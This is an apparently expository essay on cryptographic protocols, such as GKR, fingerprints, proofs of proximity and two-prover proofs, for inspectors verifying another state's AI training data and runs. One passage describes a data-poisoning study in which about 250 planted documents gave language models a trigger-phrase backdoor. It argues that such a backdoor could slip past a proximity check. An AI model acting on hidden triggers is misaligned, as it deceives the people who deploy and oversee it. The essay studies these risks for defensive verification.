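Computing each weight from scratch takes 47 multiplications per word, including the one by the word itself. If the words arrive in order, the verifier needs only about one per word. It combines neighbouring words a and b into a + r(b − a), where r is the coordinate for the last label bit, then combines neighbouring results using the next coordinate, and so on. The toy data give 3 + 7 · (1 − 3) = −11 and 4 + 7 · (2 − 4) = −10, and then −11 + 5 · (−10 + 11) = −6, which is 91 again. This takes three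 multiplications for four words. The verifier stores at most one unfinished value per level, so a petabyte adds 47 field elements to its memory. *Multilinear polynomials and multilinear extensions (MLEs)*, a set of online notes, likewise gives n multiplications for n words, compared with 2n for the standard method.

The following figures assume a link of 100 gigabits per second and 10⁹ field multiplications per second on each core.

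| | One fingerprint | 1,000 fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the petabyte | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| Computing, one multiplication per word | 35 core-hours | 35,000 core-hours |
| Computing, 47 multiplications per word | 1,600 core-hours | 1.6 million core-hours |
| Storage | 768 bytes | 768 kilobytes |

The assumed speed is optimistic for a 128-bit field, where one multiplication takes several machine instructions. Even at a tenth of that speed, twenty cores would compute a single fingerprint in less than a day. The 1,000 fingerprints in the last column need about 10¹⁷ multiplications, roughly a hundred-millionth of the arithmetic in the training run.

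Checking the training itself may require more reading. If the prover hands over the weights after every thousand steps to make the circuit shallower, the verifier has another 10¹⁵ numbers to read. At eight bytes each, reading them takes about a week on the same link. A state could still do this. The obstacle is getting access to the data and the weights.

### Choosing the questions later

The fingerprint does not depend on what the verifier will ask, so an inspector could take it this year and decide next year which claims to test. Testing most claims about the data alone requires only a short conversation.

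Cormode, Thaler and Yi give a protocol for retrieving any stretch of the data. The prover sends the words and then helps the verifier rebuild the fingerprint from them, level by level. Retrieving 1,000 consecutive words took less than a kilobyte of messages beyond the words themselves. An inspector who hears a rumour about one document could ask for it long after reading the dataset. In other protocols, the prover counts the distinct items in the stream, or lists every item that makes up more than a given share of it and proves that none was left out.

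Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler also cover pattern matching, in which the prover proves how often a given passage occurs in a text, much like Vollmer's check for leaked test questions. For a text of 131,072 characters, the prover needed eight minutes and the verifier a hundredth of a second. They exchanged 56 kilobytes over about 1,500 rounds. If the prover's time grew in proportion to the length of the text, it would need about 15,000 core-years for a text with as many characters as a petabyte has words. A large data centre could do that in a few weeks, and newer provers would be faster.

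### Why each fingerprint serves one audit

By the end of an audit, the prover knows most of the secret point, because the verifier has sent it the challenges that determine the point. Knowing even part of the point is enough for the prover to cheat.

In the toy example the verifier reveals the first coordinate, 5, and can keep the second secret because the protocol ends there. The prover now looks for other data whose extension has the same values wherever the first coordinate is 5, and finds (8, 1, 8, 2). The squares of these numbers add up to 133, which is 36 modulo 97, while the true total is 30. If the verifier asks again with the same fingerprint, the prover can claim 36 and run the protocol honestly on the false data, without needing to know that the second coordinate is 7. Its first polynomial, X² + 2X + 65, has the value 3 at X = 5, as the true one does. Its messages after that are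 correct, so the verifier's check against 91 succeeds.

Someone with a real dataset could do the same by changing a few unimportant words. This attack needs almost no computing power. A prover that learns the point can break the protocol completely without the verifier noticing.

The remedy is to compute many fingerprints, with independent points, during the same pass. A thousand audits need a thousand fingerprints of 768 bytes each. The verifier has to choose the number before the pass, since it cannot make more afterwards. An interrupted audit also uses up a fingerprint, because it reveals coordinates. A prover could therefore exhaust the supply by repeatedly blaming dropped connections, so a treaty would have to specify what happens after an interrupted audit.

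The verifier can still use one fingerprint for many questions if it asks them together. Cormode, Thaler and Yi point out that several queries can safely run in parallel, round by round, with the same challenges. The prover must then commit to its response to every query before it sees the next coordinate. A question that depends on an earlier answer needs a new fingerprint.

Protocols with a single message from the prover avoid the problem because the verifier never reveals its point. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler describe such protocols for sums of squares, matrix-vector products and some graph problems. These protocols need more space. When memory and proof length are balanced, each grows with the square root of the data size, reaching about 11 million field elements, or 180 megabytes, for a petabyte. The guarantee on reuse also assumes that the prover does not learn whether the verifier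 accepted. States would find that hard to arrange because a failed audit presumably has consequences, so it would be safer for the verifier to stop using a fingerprint after the first failure.

### When the stream is not the training data

A state that inspects a rival's training run is in a much weaker position than a cloud customer, which knows what it uploaded. In the state's case, the prover owns the data and decides what the verifier sees.

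Suppose the training run ended last year and the verifier arrives today. The prover can remove the banned sources before showing the verifier the data, and every later proof about the data alone will then hold only for the cleaned dataset.

A proof of the whole training computation does better, since training on the cleaned data would produce different weights from the declared ones. The prover would need a clean dataset that leads to the same weights. Such datasets may well exist, because there are 2 to the power 8 × 10¹⁵ possible one-petabyte datasets but only 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ possible settings of a trillion 16-bit weights, so vast numbers of datasets must share their final weights. Finding one that also looks like ordinary text is presumably infeasible, but relying on that means assuming a limit on the prover's computing power, which the parties wanted to avoid. If the prover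 did find one, the verifier would rightly accept the GKR proof, because the declared data really would produce the declared weights, even though the prover made the model with different data.

The inspectors could instead read the data during training, using a device on the cable between the storage and the chips. The device could keep up, because a petabyte spread over a sixty-day run is 24 million 64-bit words per second, about what a single core processed in 2011. But the inspectors would also have to make sure that the chips have no other source of data, such as a second cable or a disk inside the building, and they cannot do that with any computation on the stream.

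### Who runs the reading machine

The data's owner has its own reason to refuse, because a verifier could keep a copy. An honest verifier needs only 768 bytes of memory to run the protocol, but a dishonest one could record a petabyte on a few dozen large hard disks. The owner will therefore want to keep the reading machine inside its own building and check whatever leaves it.

The verifier can load its secret points into the machine beforehand, so the machine only has to output the 16-byte value of F for each fingerprint. The verifier can also load a list of random numbers and have the machine add a different one to each value, which hides the values from the owner's guards without any computational assumption. A thousand fingerprints take up 16 kilobytes, and the owner can limit the output to that size without understanding the contents.

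A dishonest verifier can still do harm with sixteen kilobytes. If it loads a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, it gets back the data word at that position. With a thousand such points, it can read a thousand words of its choice, enough for a password or a page of a confidential document. The owner wants proof that the points are random but must not see them.

Both sides also have to trust the machine. It could leak the points or compute the fingerprints from other data if the owner has tampered with it, or hide a copy of the data for someone to collect later if the verifier has. The program is only a few lines long, so it is easier to inspect than the hardware. Treaty proposals for jointly guarded facilities try to address both risks. In such an arrangement, soundness depends on locks, seals and chips rather than on the prover's computing power.

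A trusted reading machine would not keep the data secret during the audit either, because the prover's messages are computed from the data and the weights. The rough estimate for a GKR proof of a whole training run is about 56 terabytes of messages, while a trillion 16-bit weights take up only two terabytes. Nothing in plain GKR stops the verifier from trying to work out the weights from these messages.

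### Hiding the data behind commitments

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version of GKR that works for secret data. The verifier learns only that the claim is true.

1. The prover commits to every bit of the data.
2. The parties run GKR, but the prover sends commitments to its messages in place of the messages. The verifier can still play its part, because all it ever sends is random challenges.
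3. The prover shows, with an older general-purpose zero-knowledge proof, that the committed messages and data would have passed all of the verifier's checks.

The older proof would be impractical for the training computation itself, but here it only has to cover the verifier's checks, which are much smaller. One of these checks is the final input check, a weighted sum over all the secret bits, so the statement to prove is at least as long as the data. For k secret bits and a circuit of depth d, the communication is k · poly(κ, d), where κ is the security parameter that sets how hard the commitments are to break.

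Soundness remains unconditional because the commitments bind unconditionally. Das and colleagues get this property from a commitment scheme by the cryptographer Moni Naor. The scheme uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random seed of κ bits into 3κ bits that look random to anyone with limited computing power. The verifier first sends a random string R of 3κ bits. To commit to a bit, the prover picks a seed s and computes G(s). It sends G(s) unchanged if the bit is 0, and flips the bits of G(s) wherever R has a 1 before sending it if the bit is 1.

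To open a commitment both ways, the prover would need two seeds whose outputs differ in exactly the positions where R has a 1. Writing k for κ, there are 2²ᵏ pairs of seeds, so such a pair exists for at most 2²ᵏ of the 2³ᵏ possible strings R. For every other R, no such seeds exist, so the prover cannot cheat. One random R therefore makes all the commitments binding, except with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Secrecy, however, lasts only as long as nobody can tell the generator's output from random bits.

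With κ = 128, each bit of data becomes a commitment of 384 bits. A petabyte of data becomes 384 petabytes of commitments, which take almost a year to send at 100 gigabits per second, before the parties have begun the proof.

Encryption brings this down to about one petabyte. The prover commits bit by bit to a short key and sends the dataset encrypted under that key. The circuit in the claim begins by decrypting the data, so the encrypted petabyte is public input and only the key is secret input. The commitment to the key is unconditionally binding, and the key and the encrypted file together determine the data, so the prover cannot change the data later. The verifier handles the public part of the final input check by reading the encrypted file, which takes 22 hours as before. If it keeps the file, it can evaluate the extension at a new point for every audit and no longer needs a stock of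 fingerprints.

Nassar and Rothblum reduce the communication differently in *Succinct Interactive Oracle Proofs*. They start from proofs in which the verifier reads only a few bits of each message, and turn these into zero-knowledge proofs of nearly the same length. For claims that a computer can check with little memory, such proofs can have a length polynomial, or even linear, in the size of the secret data. It is unclear whether checking a training run, which keeps terabytes of weights in memory, would count as using little memory.

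In the encrypted version, the rival has a complete copy of the dataset, and only a computational assumption keeps it from reading that copy. For ordinary interactive proofs, such an assumption is unavoidable. *On Probabilistic Checking in Perfect Zero Knowledge* (2016) restates the result that if one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to invert), every claim with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one. If they do not exist, zero-knowledge proofs cover almost nothing beyond what the verifier could have computed alone.

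States do not usually give an adversary a whole encrypted archive to keep. The adversary can wait decades for a better attack on the encryption, or look for a spy who can copy the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. By then the training data may have lost its commercial value, but the private messages or medical records in it might still be sensitive.

Secrecy without a computational assumption is possible if the verifier's memory is small. *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2023) constructs streaming versions of sum-check in which even a dishonest verifier learns almost nothing extra, however long it computes. The protocols begin with a random string somewhat longer than the data, and the probability of a leak approaches zero more slowly than the usual cryptographic standard requires. More importantly, the guarantee holds only if the dishonest verifier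 is also a streaming algorithm, with room for only a tiny fraction of what it sees. The verifier still sees the data unencrypted, so the protocols do not protect them from a state that can record them.

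## Checking a dataset while reading only part of it

A verifier who fingerprinted a petabyte of data some years ago may later want to check only that the same data is still there. Rereading all of it takes 22 hours on a fast link and gives the verifier a second chance to copy it, which the owner will resist. Both sides would prefer a check that reads only a small part of the data. How much the verifier must read depends on what it kept from its first visit and on who has held the data since.

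### Data that the prover stores

Suppose the verifier read all n bits once, kept a secret fingerprint of s bits and left the data with the prover. At each later check it reads t bits. Naor and Rothblum, in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, prove that if the prover has unlimited computing power, then

s × t = Ω(n)

which means that the product is at least some constant times n. They ask little of the verifier. It must accept unaltered data with probability 0.95, and it must reject with probability 0.9 if the prover has changed the stored string so much that nobody can recover the original from it. The verifier may also store the data in any encoding it likes, however long.

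For one petabyte, n is 8 × 10¹⁵. Ignoring the constant, the bound gives these figures:

| Secret fingerprint | Reading per check |
|---|---|
| 256 bits | 3.9 TB |
| 768 bytes, as for GKR | 163 GB |
| 1 MB | 125 MB |
| 11 MB | 11 MB |
| 1 GB | 125 KB |

The bound comes from the study of memory checking, which Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor began in 1991. A memory checker passes a user's requests to store and retrieve items on to a large unreliable memory, and uses a small private memory to detect wrong answers. An online checker must catch a wrong answer immediately. Naor and Rothblum show how to turn any online checker into a check of a whole stored file that uses about the same resources, so their bound covers online checkers too. An offline checker may wait until the end of a long series of requests. It needs private memory that grows only with the logarithm of n, but the user cannot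 rely on any single answer until the series ends.

A fairly simple scheme matches the bound:

1. During its first visit, the verifier encodes the data with an error-correcting code. The code doubles their length, and the encodings of any two different datasets differ in at least a tenth of their positions.
2. It splits the encoded data into chunks, draws one secret random hash function and keeps the function's value on each chunk as a secret tag of a few bits.
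3. At each check, it picks 60 random positions, reads the chunks that contain them and compares each chunk with its tag.

The code can repair any damage to less than a twentieth of the positions, so a prover must change at least a twentieth of them to destroy the data. If the verifier checks sixty random positions, the probability that none of them was changed is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A changed chunk still matches its tag with probability at most 5%, however much computing power the prover has, because the prover chose the change without seeing anything that depends on the hash function. The verifier therefore catches such a prover at least 90% of the time.

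With chunks of 11 megabytes, the encoded petabyte has about 180 million chunks. Five-bit tags for all of them take up 112 megabytes, which a laptop could hold. The 60 chunks the verifier reads total 670 megabytes, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 100 gigabits per second. The verifier can repeat the check indefinitely because it picks new positions every time and never reveals a tag. A GKR fingerprint can be used for only one audit.

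If the verifier accepts, the original dataset can still be recovered from the stored string, but a prover that flips 1% of the encoded bits will often pass. This is harmless as long as everyone who uses the data decodes the string first.

### Why the product cannot be smaller

The proof starts from a problem about comparing two files. Alice has a file x and Bob has a file y, each n bits long. Each sends one message to Carol, who has to say whether the files are equal. If Alice and Bob shared a secret random hash function, a few bits from each would be enough. Without shared secrets, they can each encode their file with the same error-correcting code and write the result in a square grid. Alice sends a random row, Bob sends a random column, and Carol compares the one cell where they cross. If the files differ, she will almost certainly notice after a few repetitions. Each message is about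 √n bits long. Babai and Kimmel proved that the product of the two message lengths must be at least proportional to n, so no method is essentially better.

A scheme for checking stored data would give Alice and Bob a protocol. Alice encodes x and sends Carol the secret fingerprint, which has s bits. Bob encodes y, chooses positions to read the way the verifier would, and sends Carol the t bits he finds there. Carol then decides whether to accept, as the verifier would. If x and y are equal, this is an ordinary check of unaltered data, and she should accept. If they differ, it is a check in which the prover has swapped one dataset for another, and she should reject. Therefore s × t must be at least as large as Babai and Kimmel's lower bound.

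This argument works only if the verifier's choice of positions does not depend on the secret fingerprint, because Bob has to pick the positions without knowing it. A verifier whose choice does depend on the fingerprint can do far better, but only once. It memorises 60 random positions in the encoded petabyte and the bits there, which takes about 400 bytes, and later rereads only those 60 bits. The prover sees which positions the verifier reads during that check, so it can then replace everything else and pass the same check next time.

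Naor and Rothblum prove that every such scheme has this weakness. After watching a number of checks proportional to s, a prover with unlimited computing power can predict quite accurately which positions the verifier will read next. They use these predictions to tell Bob which positions to read, which fills the gap in the proof.

The bound therefore applies to fingerprints that must last for any number of checks. A treaty might need only ten checks a year for twenty years. The verifier could then store 200 separate lists of 60 positions, about 83 kilobytes in all, and use one list per check, reading 60 bits each time. Soundness would remain unconditional until the verifier had used every list.

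### Beating the bound requires a computational assumption

A verifier that accepts computational soundness can use a secret key as a short fingerprint that lasts. Next to each encoded bit it stores a tag, which it computes from the key, the position and the bit with a pseudorandom function. The function's outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing power, so to change a bit, the prover would have to guess the new tag. At each check the verifier reads a constant number of bits and their tags, perhaps a few hundred bits in all, however large the dataset is.

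Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Naor and Rothblum also prove a converse, that any efficient scheme that beats their bound by a large enough constant factor implies that one-way functions exist, at least in a slightly weakened form (hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths). If no such one-way functions existed, an efficient prover could make the predictions that otherwise require unlimited computing power, and would defeat the scheme. So a verifier that keeps 32 bytes and reads a few kilobytes in each of many checks is relying on a computational assumption, whatever the details of its method.

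Even with a cryptographic assumption, data that change take more work to check than data that stay fixed, because a prover could answer with an old version of a word and the tag that was valid then. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa) shows that for data of size n, an online checker whose private memory is much smaller than the data needs at least about log n / log log n accesses for each request. For a petabyte, this is roughly nine, ignoring constant factors. If both sides fix the training set on the first day, the verifier avoids this overhead.

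These schemes show that the prover still has the dataset it had on the first day, but they don't verify computations, so they can't show which model the prover trained on that dataset. GKR could verify the training, but a verifier that reads only 11 megabytes cannot carry out GKR's final input check.

### Data that the prover cannot alter

A verifier can do more if the data are stored where the prover cannot change them. Suppose the two states deposit a copy of the dataset in a jointly guarded vault. The verifier can ask for any bit in the vault and trust the answer, while the prover works from its own copy. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson developed a general theory of proofs for this situation in *Interactive proofs of proximity* (2013).

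In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier accepts if the claim is true of the data. It rejects with high probability if the data are ε-far from every dataset for which the claim is true, meaning that more than a fraction ε of the bits would have to change. If the claim is false but changing at most a fraction ε of the bits would make it true, the verifier may accept or reject. This weaker kind of soundness is unavoidable, because a verifier that reads few bits will usually miss a change to a single bit. It still does not depend on cryptographic assumptions.

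The construction in Goldreich (2026), *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, begins by running GKR up to the final input check. This leaves the verifier with a claim about the extension's value at a random point r.

One such claim is not enough. In the toy example, the data were (3, 1, 4, 2), and the last word had weight 35 at the point (5, 7). Increasing the last word by a increases the extension's value there by 35a, which can be made any number modulo 97 by choosing a. So whatever false value the prover claims at (5, 7), changing only the last word can produce a dataset with that value. A verifier that reads a single word would probably miss the change.

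The verifier can fix this by running GKR many times in parallel with independent challenges, which produces many claims about different random points. A dataset that differs in one word might satisfy one false claim by luck, but is unlikely to satisfy them all. The verifier needs enough runs to rule out every dataset within a fraction ε of the real one for which the original claim is false. For a petabyte, about 2 to the power 2.5 × 10⁹ datasets differ from the real one by at most 11 megabytes' worth of bits. In the field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements, a given wrong dataset satisfies the claim from one run of a circuit of depth 1,000 with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁹, so the verifier needs about 23 million runs.

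After these runs, the data either satisfy all the claims or are far from any dataset that does. Deciding which case holds is the polynomial-evaluation problem.

### Folding the data

A crude solution is for the prover to send a full copy of the dataset. The verifier checks the claims against the copy and compares about 1/ε random positions with the vault. This needs little reading from the vault but a petabyte of communication. Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead*, shorten the message by folding the data first:

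1. The verifier divides the dataset into two halves, according to the first bit of each label. For every claim about the whole, the prover states the corresponding values for the two halves, and the verifier checks that they fit together.
2. The verifier draws a random number c. The parties replace the two halves with their sum, after multiplying the second half by c. They combine the claims in the same way.
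3. They repeat this until the folded data are about as long as the list of claims. The prover sends the folded data, and the verifier checks the claims against them and recomputes a few random positions from the vault.

With c = 10, the toy data fold into (3 + 10 · 4, 1 + 10 · 2) = (43, 21). If the last word were 3 instead of 2, they would fold into (43, 31), so one wrong word in four would become one in two. Each fold halves the length but usually keeps the number of errors, so a random position is twice as likely to reveal an error. But each folded word also depends on twice as many words in the vault. These two effects cancel, so the verifier still reads about 1/ε bits in total, but it benefits because the prover's message is much shorter.

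Adding the two halves reduces the number of errors if both are wrong in the same places. To prevent this, the verifier first shifts the labels of one half by a random amount. This makes the errors unlikely to line up, but it doubles the number of claims, which another short exchange brings back down. The 2020 version of the protocol used a broader family of rearrangements. Goyal, Hong and Kalai discovered that some of these turned a multilinear extension into a polynomial of higher degree, which broke the proof. Rothblum and Rothblum fixed this in June 2026 by using only shifts, with little extra overhead.

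According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the verifier can do all its reading at the end. An inspector could therefore hold the whole conversation over an ordinary link and then send the vault's guards a list of positions to read.

### What it costs

The verifier reads O(1/ε) bits, and the parties exchange ε · n · D · polylog(S) bits, where D is the depth of the circuit and S its size. For shallow circuits, the product of reading and communication is about n, as in the bound for stored data. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson's original protocol achieved about √n for each. Goldreich points out that 1/ε is only the minimum amount of reading, and that a verifier that reads more can communicate less. Kalai and Rothblum showed, under a reasonable cryptographic assumption, that the product must be at least proportional to n for some shallow computations, so a general protocol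 can't be expected to reduce both much further.

The estimates below for a petabyte assume, as before, that GKR takes about 350 field elements per layer. They include the parallel GKR runs but not the folding, and they ignore constants in the amount of data read.

| Change that can pass | Reading from the vault | Messages for a claim of depth 1,000 | Messages for a whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|
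| 11 MB | 11 MB (9 × 10⁷ bits) | 130 TB | 1.6 billion TB |
| 1 MB | 125 MB | 13 TB | 160 million TB |
| 1 KB | 125 GB | 17 GB | 220,000 TB |

The stricter checks need fewer messages because there are fewer nearby datasets to rule out. For a claim of depth 1,000, the bottom row is clearly the best, even though its amounts of reading and communication are not equal. The verifier reads about 1/8,000 of the petabyte and receives 17 gigabytes. The prover must run about 3,000 GKR proofs at once, which takes a lot of computation but is possible for a simple claim.

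For a whole training run, with an estimated depth of 10¹⁰, every row is impractical. Even in the last row, the prover would have to send 220 times the size of the dataset. A verifier with access to the vault should read the whole petabyte instead, since this takes 22 hours and gives exact soundness with a single GKR run. Proofs of proximity are useful for shallow claims about the data, such as counts, searches and comparisons.

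The number of rounds also grows with depth, although running GKR in parallel does not add rounds. Rothblum and colleagues prove that, for some very simple properties, keeping the number of rounds constant forces reading and communication together to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. With two rounds, that power is about 1/2.

The vault is also hard to replace with secret tags. Suppose the prover keeps the data, and the verifier holds an 11-megabyte secret with one tag for each 11-megabyte chunk. The verifier has to read a whole chunk to authenticate one bit. If the 9 × 10⁷ positions it checks were spread at random over about as many chunks, they would hit 63% of the chunks, so it would read most of the petabyte. With 100 gigabytes of secret tags, the chunks would be much smaller, and the verifier would read about 110 gigabytes. That is feasible, but the verifier would have to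 carry 100 gigabytes of tags out of the prover's building after its first visit, and the data's owner could not easily tell them from stolen data.

### What a close dataset can hide

When the verifier accepts, it learns that the claim is probably true of some dataset close to the one in the vault. The difference hardly matters for a claim such as "at least 60% of this text is in English". Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong. For robust computations, a proof of proximity is as good as an exact proof.

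The claim "This dataset contains nothing from the banned source" is not robust. A banned document of five kilobytes contains 40,000 bits. A verifier that reads 9 × 10⁷ random bits of the dataset's 8 × 10¹⁵ has about one chance in 2,000 of reading any of them. Even if it did, it would see only a few bits of apparently ordinary text. The prover can describe a version of the dataset with a harmless document in that place, and the claim would be true of that version.

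The distance between two datasets here is the number of positions at which they differ. If the prover inserted a document in the middle, everything after it would shift, and the two versions would differ at almost every position from there on. A careful cheat would therefore overwrite existing text with new text of the same length.

A few megabytes of training data can change how a model behaves. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported adding poisoned documents to the pretraining data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

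Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or roughly two megabytes of text. A verifier with 9 × 10⁷ queries can miss 11 megabytes of altered data, enough for five such sets. A state could therefore deposit clean data in the vault, train on a version with a backdoor and still be within the permitted distance. The experiment did not test models trained on a petabyte, and producing gibberish is simpler than most behaviours a state would want to hide. But since the number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, a verifier should not assume that a small fraction of a large dataset is harmless.

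The verifier can detect smaller changes by reading more data. It must read about 5 × 10⁸ bits, or 60 megabytes, to be likely to detect a two-megabyte change. With the 125 gigabytes in the last row of the table, it would detect a one-kilobyte change. Poisoning is therefore a reason to choose a strict setting for claims about the data alone. It is a more serious problem for claims about training, because the communication already rules out every setting in the table.

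Some claims are about proportions in a population that the verifier can only sample, such as the share of a company's chat logs that contain medical advice. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies this problem for tests of a model's behaviour, where judging an example may take a human expert. To detect an error of size g in the claimed proportion, the verifier needs about 1/g² samples but has to judge only about 1/g of them itself. The prover judges the samples, and the verifier spot-checks its answers. If the prover misstates the proportion by one percentage point, it must give wrong answers for about 1% of the samples, so a few hundred spot checks are likely to find one. The verifier still has to draw some 10,000 samples itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, interacting with the prover cannot reduce that number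 if the verifier has no control over how the samples arise.

### Data stored in encoded form

The vault could store a table of the values of the data's extension at every point, instead of the data. The final input check would then be a single lookup. This gives the verifier the oracle access that the GKR theorem assumes, so the verifier would detect even a one-bit change, which a proof of proximity can miss.

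Proofs that work from an encoded input are called holographic. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy, who studied them well before GKR.

The table for a petabyte of data would be far too long. The four words of the toy example need 97², or 9,409, entries, and a multilinear extension with 47 variables over the field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements would need about 2⁵⁹⁶⁹. Encodings with fewer variables over smaller fields can reduce the length to a fixed power of n, but even n² would be more than 10²⁸ words. The vault's guards could instead keep the plain data and compute the value at any point the verifier names. That would take one pass over the data per audit, and both states would have to trust the guards' machine to do it correctly.

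For smaller datasets, or for a short summary of a large one, a stored table is more realistic, and the prover might offer to write it. The verifier cannot assume that the prover's table contains the values of a low-degree polynomial, but it can test this by reading a few entries. It picks a random line through the table and checks that the values along it fit a low-degree polynomial in one variable. A table that passes enough of these tests agrees with a single low-degree polynomial at almost every point. The prover might still have falsified the entry at r, so instead of looking it up directly, the verifier reads other points on a random line through r and calculates the value at r from those.

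These tests show that the table encodes some dataset, but not which one. A prover that can rewrite the whole table can replace it with a flawless encoding of a different file. Naor and Rothblum raise this objection to the hope that better codes would get around their bound. In the toy example, the prover could write out the extension of (3, 1, 4, 3). Every line would fit perfectly, and the entry at (5, 7) would be 29, the value the lying prover needed.

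Chen and colleagues need only a single lookup, without a table of this kind from the prover. They consider computations that consult a large database, such as the web. The verifier queries the database's low-degree extension once, and they assume it can trust the answer. Even so, their protocol is only an argument, because the prover first fixes its own version of the extension with a computationally binding commitment.

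A verifier that cannot trust the table needs something that ties the table to the declared dataset. A secret fingerprint from an earlier visit would do this, but Naor and Rothblum's bound applies to every possible encoding of the data. If a 256-bit fingerprint has to last for any number of checks, the verifier must still read about four terabytes each time.

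## Using several provers that cannot communicate

A second prover can replace a stored table of extension values by computing only the entry the verifier asks for. If this prover does not know what the verifier has asked anyone else, its answer can depend only on the question it receives, just as a table lookup would.

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (1988). Two provers first agree on a strategy and share whatever they like, such as a long list of random numbers. Once the verifier starts asking questions, neither prover can send the other a message or see the other's conversation with the verifier. The paper compares them to two suspects who have rehearsed a joint alibi and are then questioned by the police in separate rooms. Soundness holds even if both provers have unlimited computing power, provided they cannot communicate during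 the questioning.

A single prover can convince a fast verifier of any claim that a computer could decide with a moderate amount of memory. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two isolated provers can also convince it of claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. They also describe a simple way to make the first prover answer as if from a fixed table. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the second. With ℓ questions, it notices a first prover that departs from the table with probability at least 1/ℓ. It can repeat the test until it is nearly certain to notice, and the provers may talk between repetitions.

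### The two-prover final check

Suppose the dataset is secret and the verifier has no fingerprint of it. Two provers can still complete a GKR proof:

1. The verifier runs GKR with the first prover. This ends with the claim that the data's extension equals v at a random point r.
2. The verifier draws a random line through r and sends it to the second prover, without revealing where on the line r lies.
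3. The second prover replies with a polynomial that it claims gives the extension's values along the line. For a petabyte this has degree at most 47, so the reply is 48 field elements, or 768 bytes.
4. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at r and compares the result with v.

In the toy example, the lying prover claimed a total of 35 and needed the extension to equal 29 at (5, 7). Suppose the verifier picks the line (2 + t, 1 + 2t), which reaches (5, 7) at t = 3. If the second prover answers from the data (3, 1, 4, 2), it sends 3 − 3t. At t = 3 this is −6, or 91 modulo 97, not 29, so the verifier rejects.

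The verifier tells the first prover only the point and the second prover only the line. Their answers can match with more than a tiny probability only if they follow a single low-degree polynomial at a large share of points, so the exchange is called a low-degree test. Babai and colleagues show that sum-check still works when a few of a table's entries are wrong. If the table differs from a low-degree polynomial at a fraction ε of points, with ε at most 1/4, a false sum-check claim about that polynomial passes with probability at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the field grows.

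The values of this polynomial at the 0/1 labels form one dataset, which the provers cannot change to suit the questions. But that dataset may differ from the declared one. If the provers agree beforehand to use (3, 1, 4, 3) instead, the second prover sends 5 + 2t + 2t², which equals 29 at t = 3, and the verifier accepts.

The proof therefore shows only that some dataset gives the claimed output. In the toy example, every total is the output of some dataset, and the same may be true of nearly any weights in training. The verifier can add conditions to the circuit, such as the absence of any document from a banned source, but ruling out a dataset constructed to meet them still requires an assumption about the provers' computing power. A fingerprint of the declared data would tie the proof to that data, but a verifier with a fresh fingerprint can do the final input check without a second prover.

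The second prover needs only about four multiplications per data word to compute its polynomial, or 140 core-hours for a petabyte at the speed assumed earlier. The first prover still has to run GKR.

*Verifiable Computation Using Multiple Provers* (Blumberg, Thaler, Vu and Walfish, 2014) removed the dependence on depth with a system named Clover. The second prover answers queries about the extension of all the gate values in the circuit, and a single sum-check with the first prover covers every gate. A refined version takes about 3 log S rounds for a circuit of S gates, and the provers run in time O(S log S). For 10²⁵ gates, that is about 250 rounds instead of a trillion. But a petabyte of data and a few processors are no longer enough for the second prover, because it needs all 10²⁵ gate values and so has to repeat the training.

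### Secrecy without a computational assumption

The provers' messages reveal something about the data unless the provers hide them in commitments. A single prover's commitments cannot be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, but two isolated provers' commitments can be, because one prover makes the commitment and the other opens it.

*Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (Crépeau and Yang, 2018) gives a simple version. The provers share a secret random string w. The verifier sends a random string R to the second prover, which replies with w to commit to 0, or with w flipped wherever R has a 1 to commit to 1. The first prover later opens the commitment by revealing w. With w = 0110 and R = 1011, for example, the commitment to 1 is 1101. To open it as 0, the first prover would have to announce 1101 as the shared string, which it can only guess because it has never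 seen R. With 128-bit strings, a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The verifier sees a uniformly random string whichever bit the provers chose, so it learns nothing about the bit before the opening.

Ben-Or and colleagues used a similar commitment to prove that every claim with a two-prover proof also has a zero-knowledge one that needs no computational assumption. A rival could keep the transcript for decades and learn nothing about the data from it. This is better than giving the rival an encrypted archive, provided the two provers really cannot communicate.

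### Isolated rooms

Inspectors could seal the second prover in a room. In the GKR version, it needs only a few dozen large disks and some processors, and answers one question. The inspectors only have to make sure that it receives nothing from outside except the verifier's question, so they do not have to trust the machine or examine its program. If they seal it before training begins, they also know that its data have not changed since then.

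The isolation has to last from the first challenge until the second prover answers, because a machine that learned the early challenges could choose its data to suit them. For a whole training run, that means at least about twelve days. Throughout that time, the first prover is a working data centre with power lines, cooling and staff.

A leak of 32 bytes is enough to break the proof. The first prover sends the second prover the first coordinate of r and the false value v, at 16 bytes each. The second prover uses the coordinate to find where r lies on its line, then sends any polynomial that equals v at that point. In the toy example, the message would be "5, 29". The second prover solves 2 + t = 5 and can reply with the constant 29. A hidden radio or a pattern in the power supply could carry 32 bytes in a moment.

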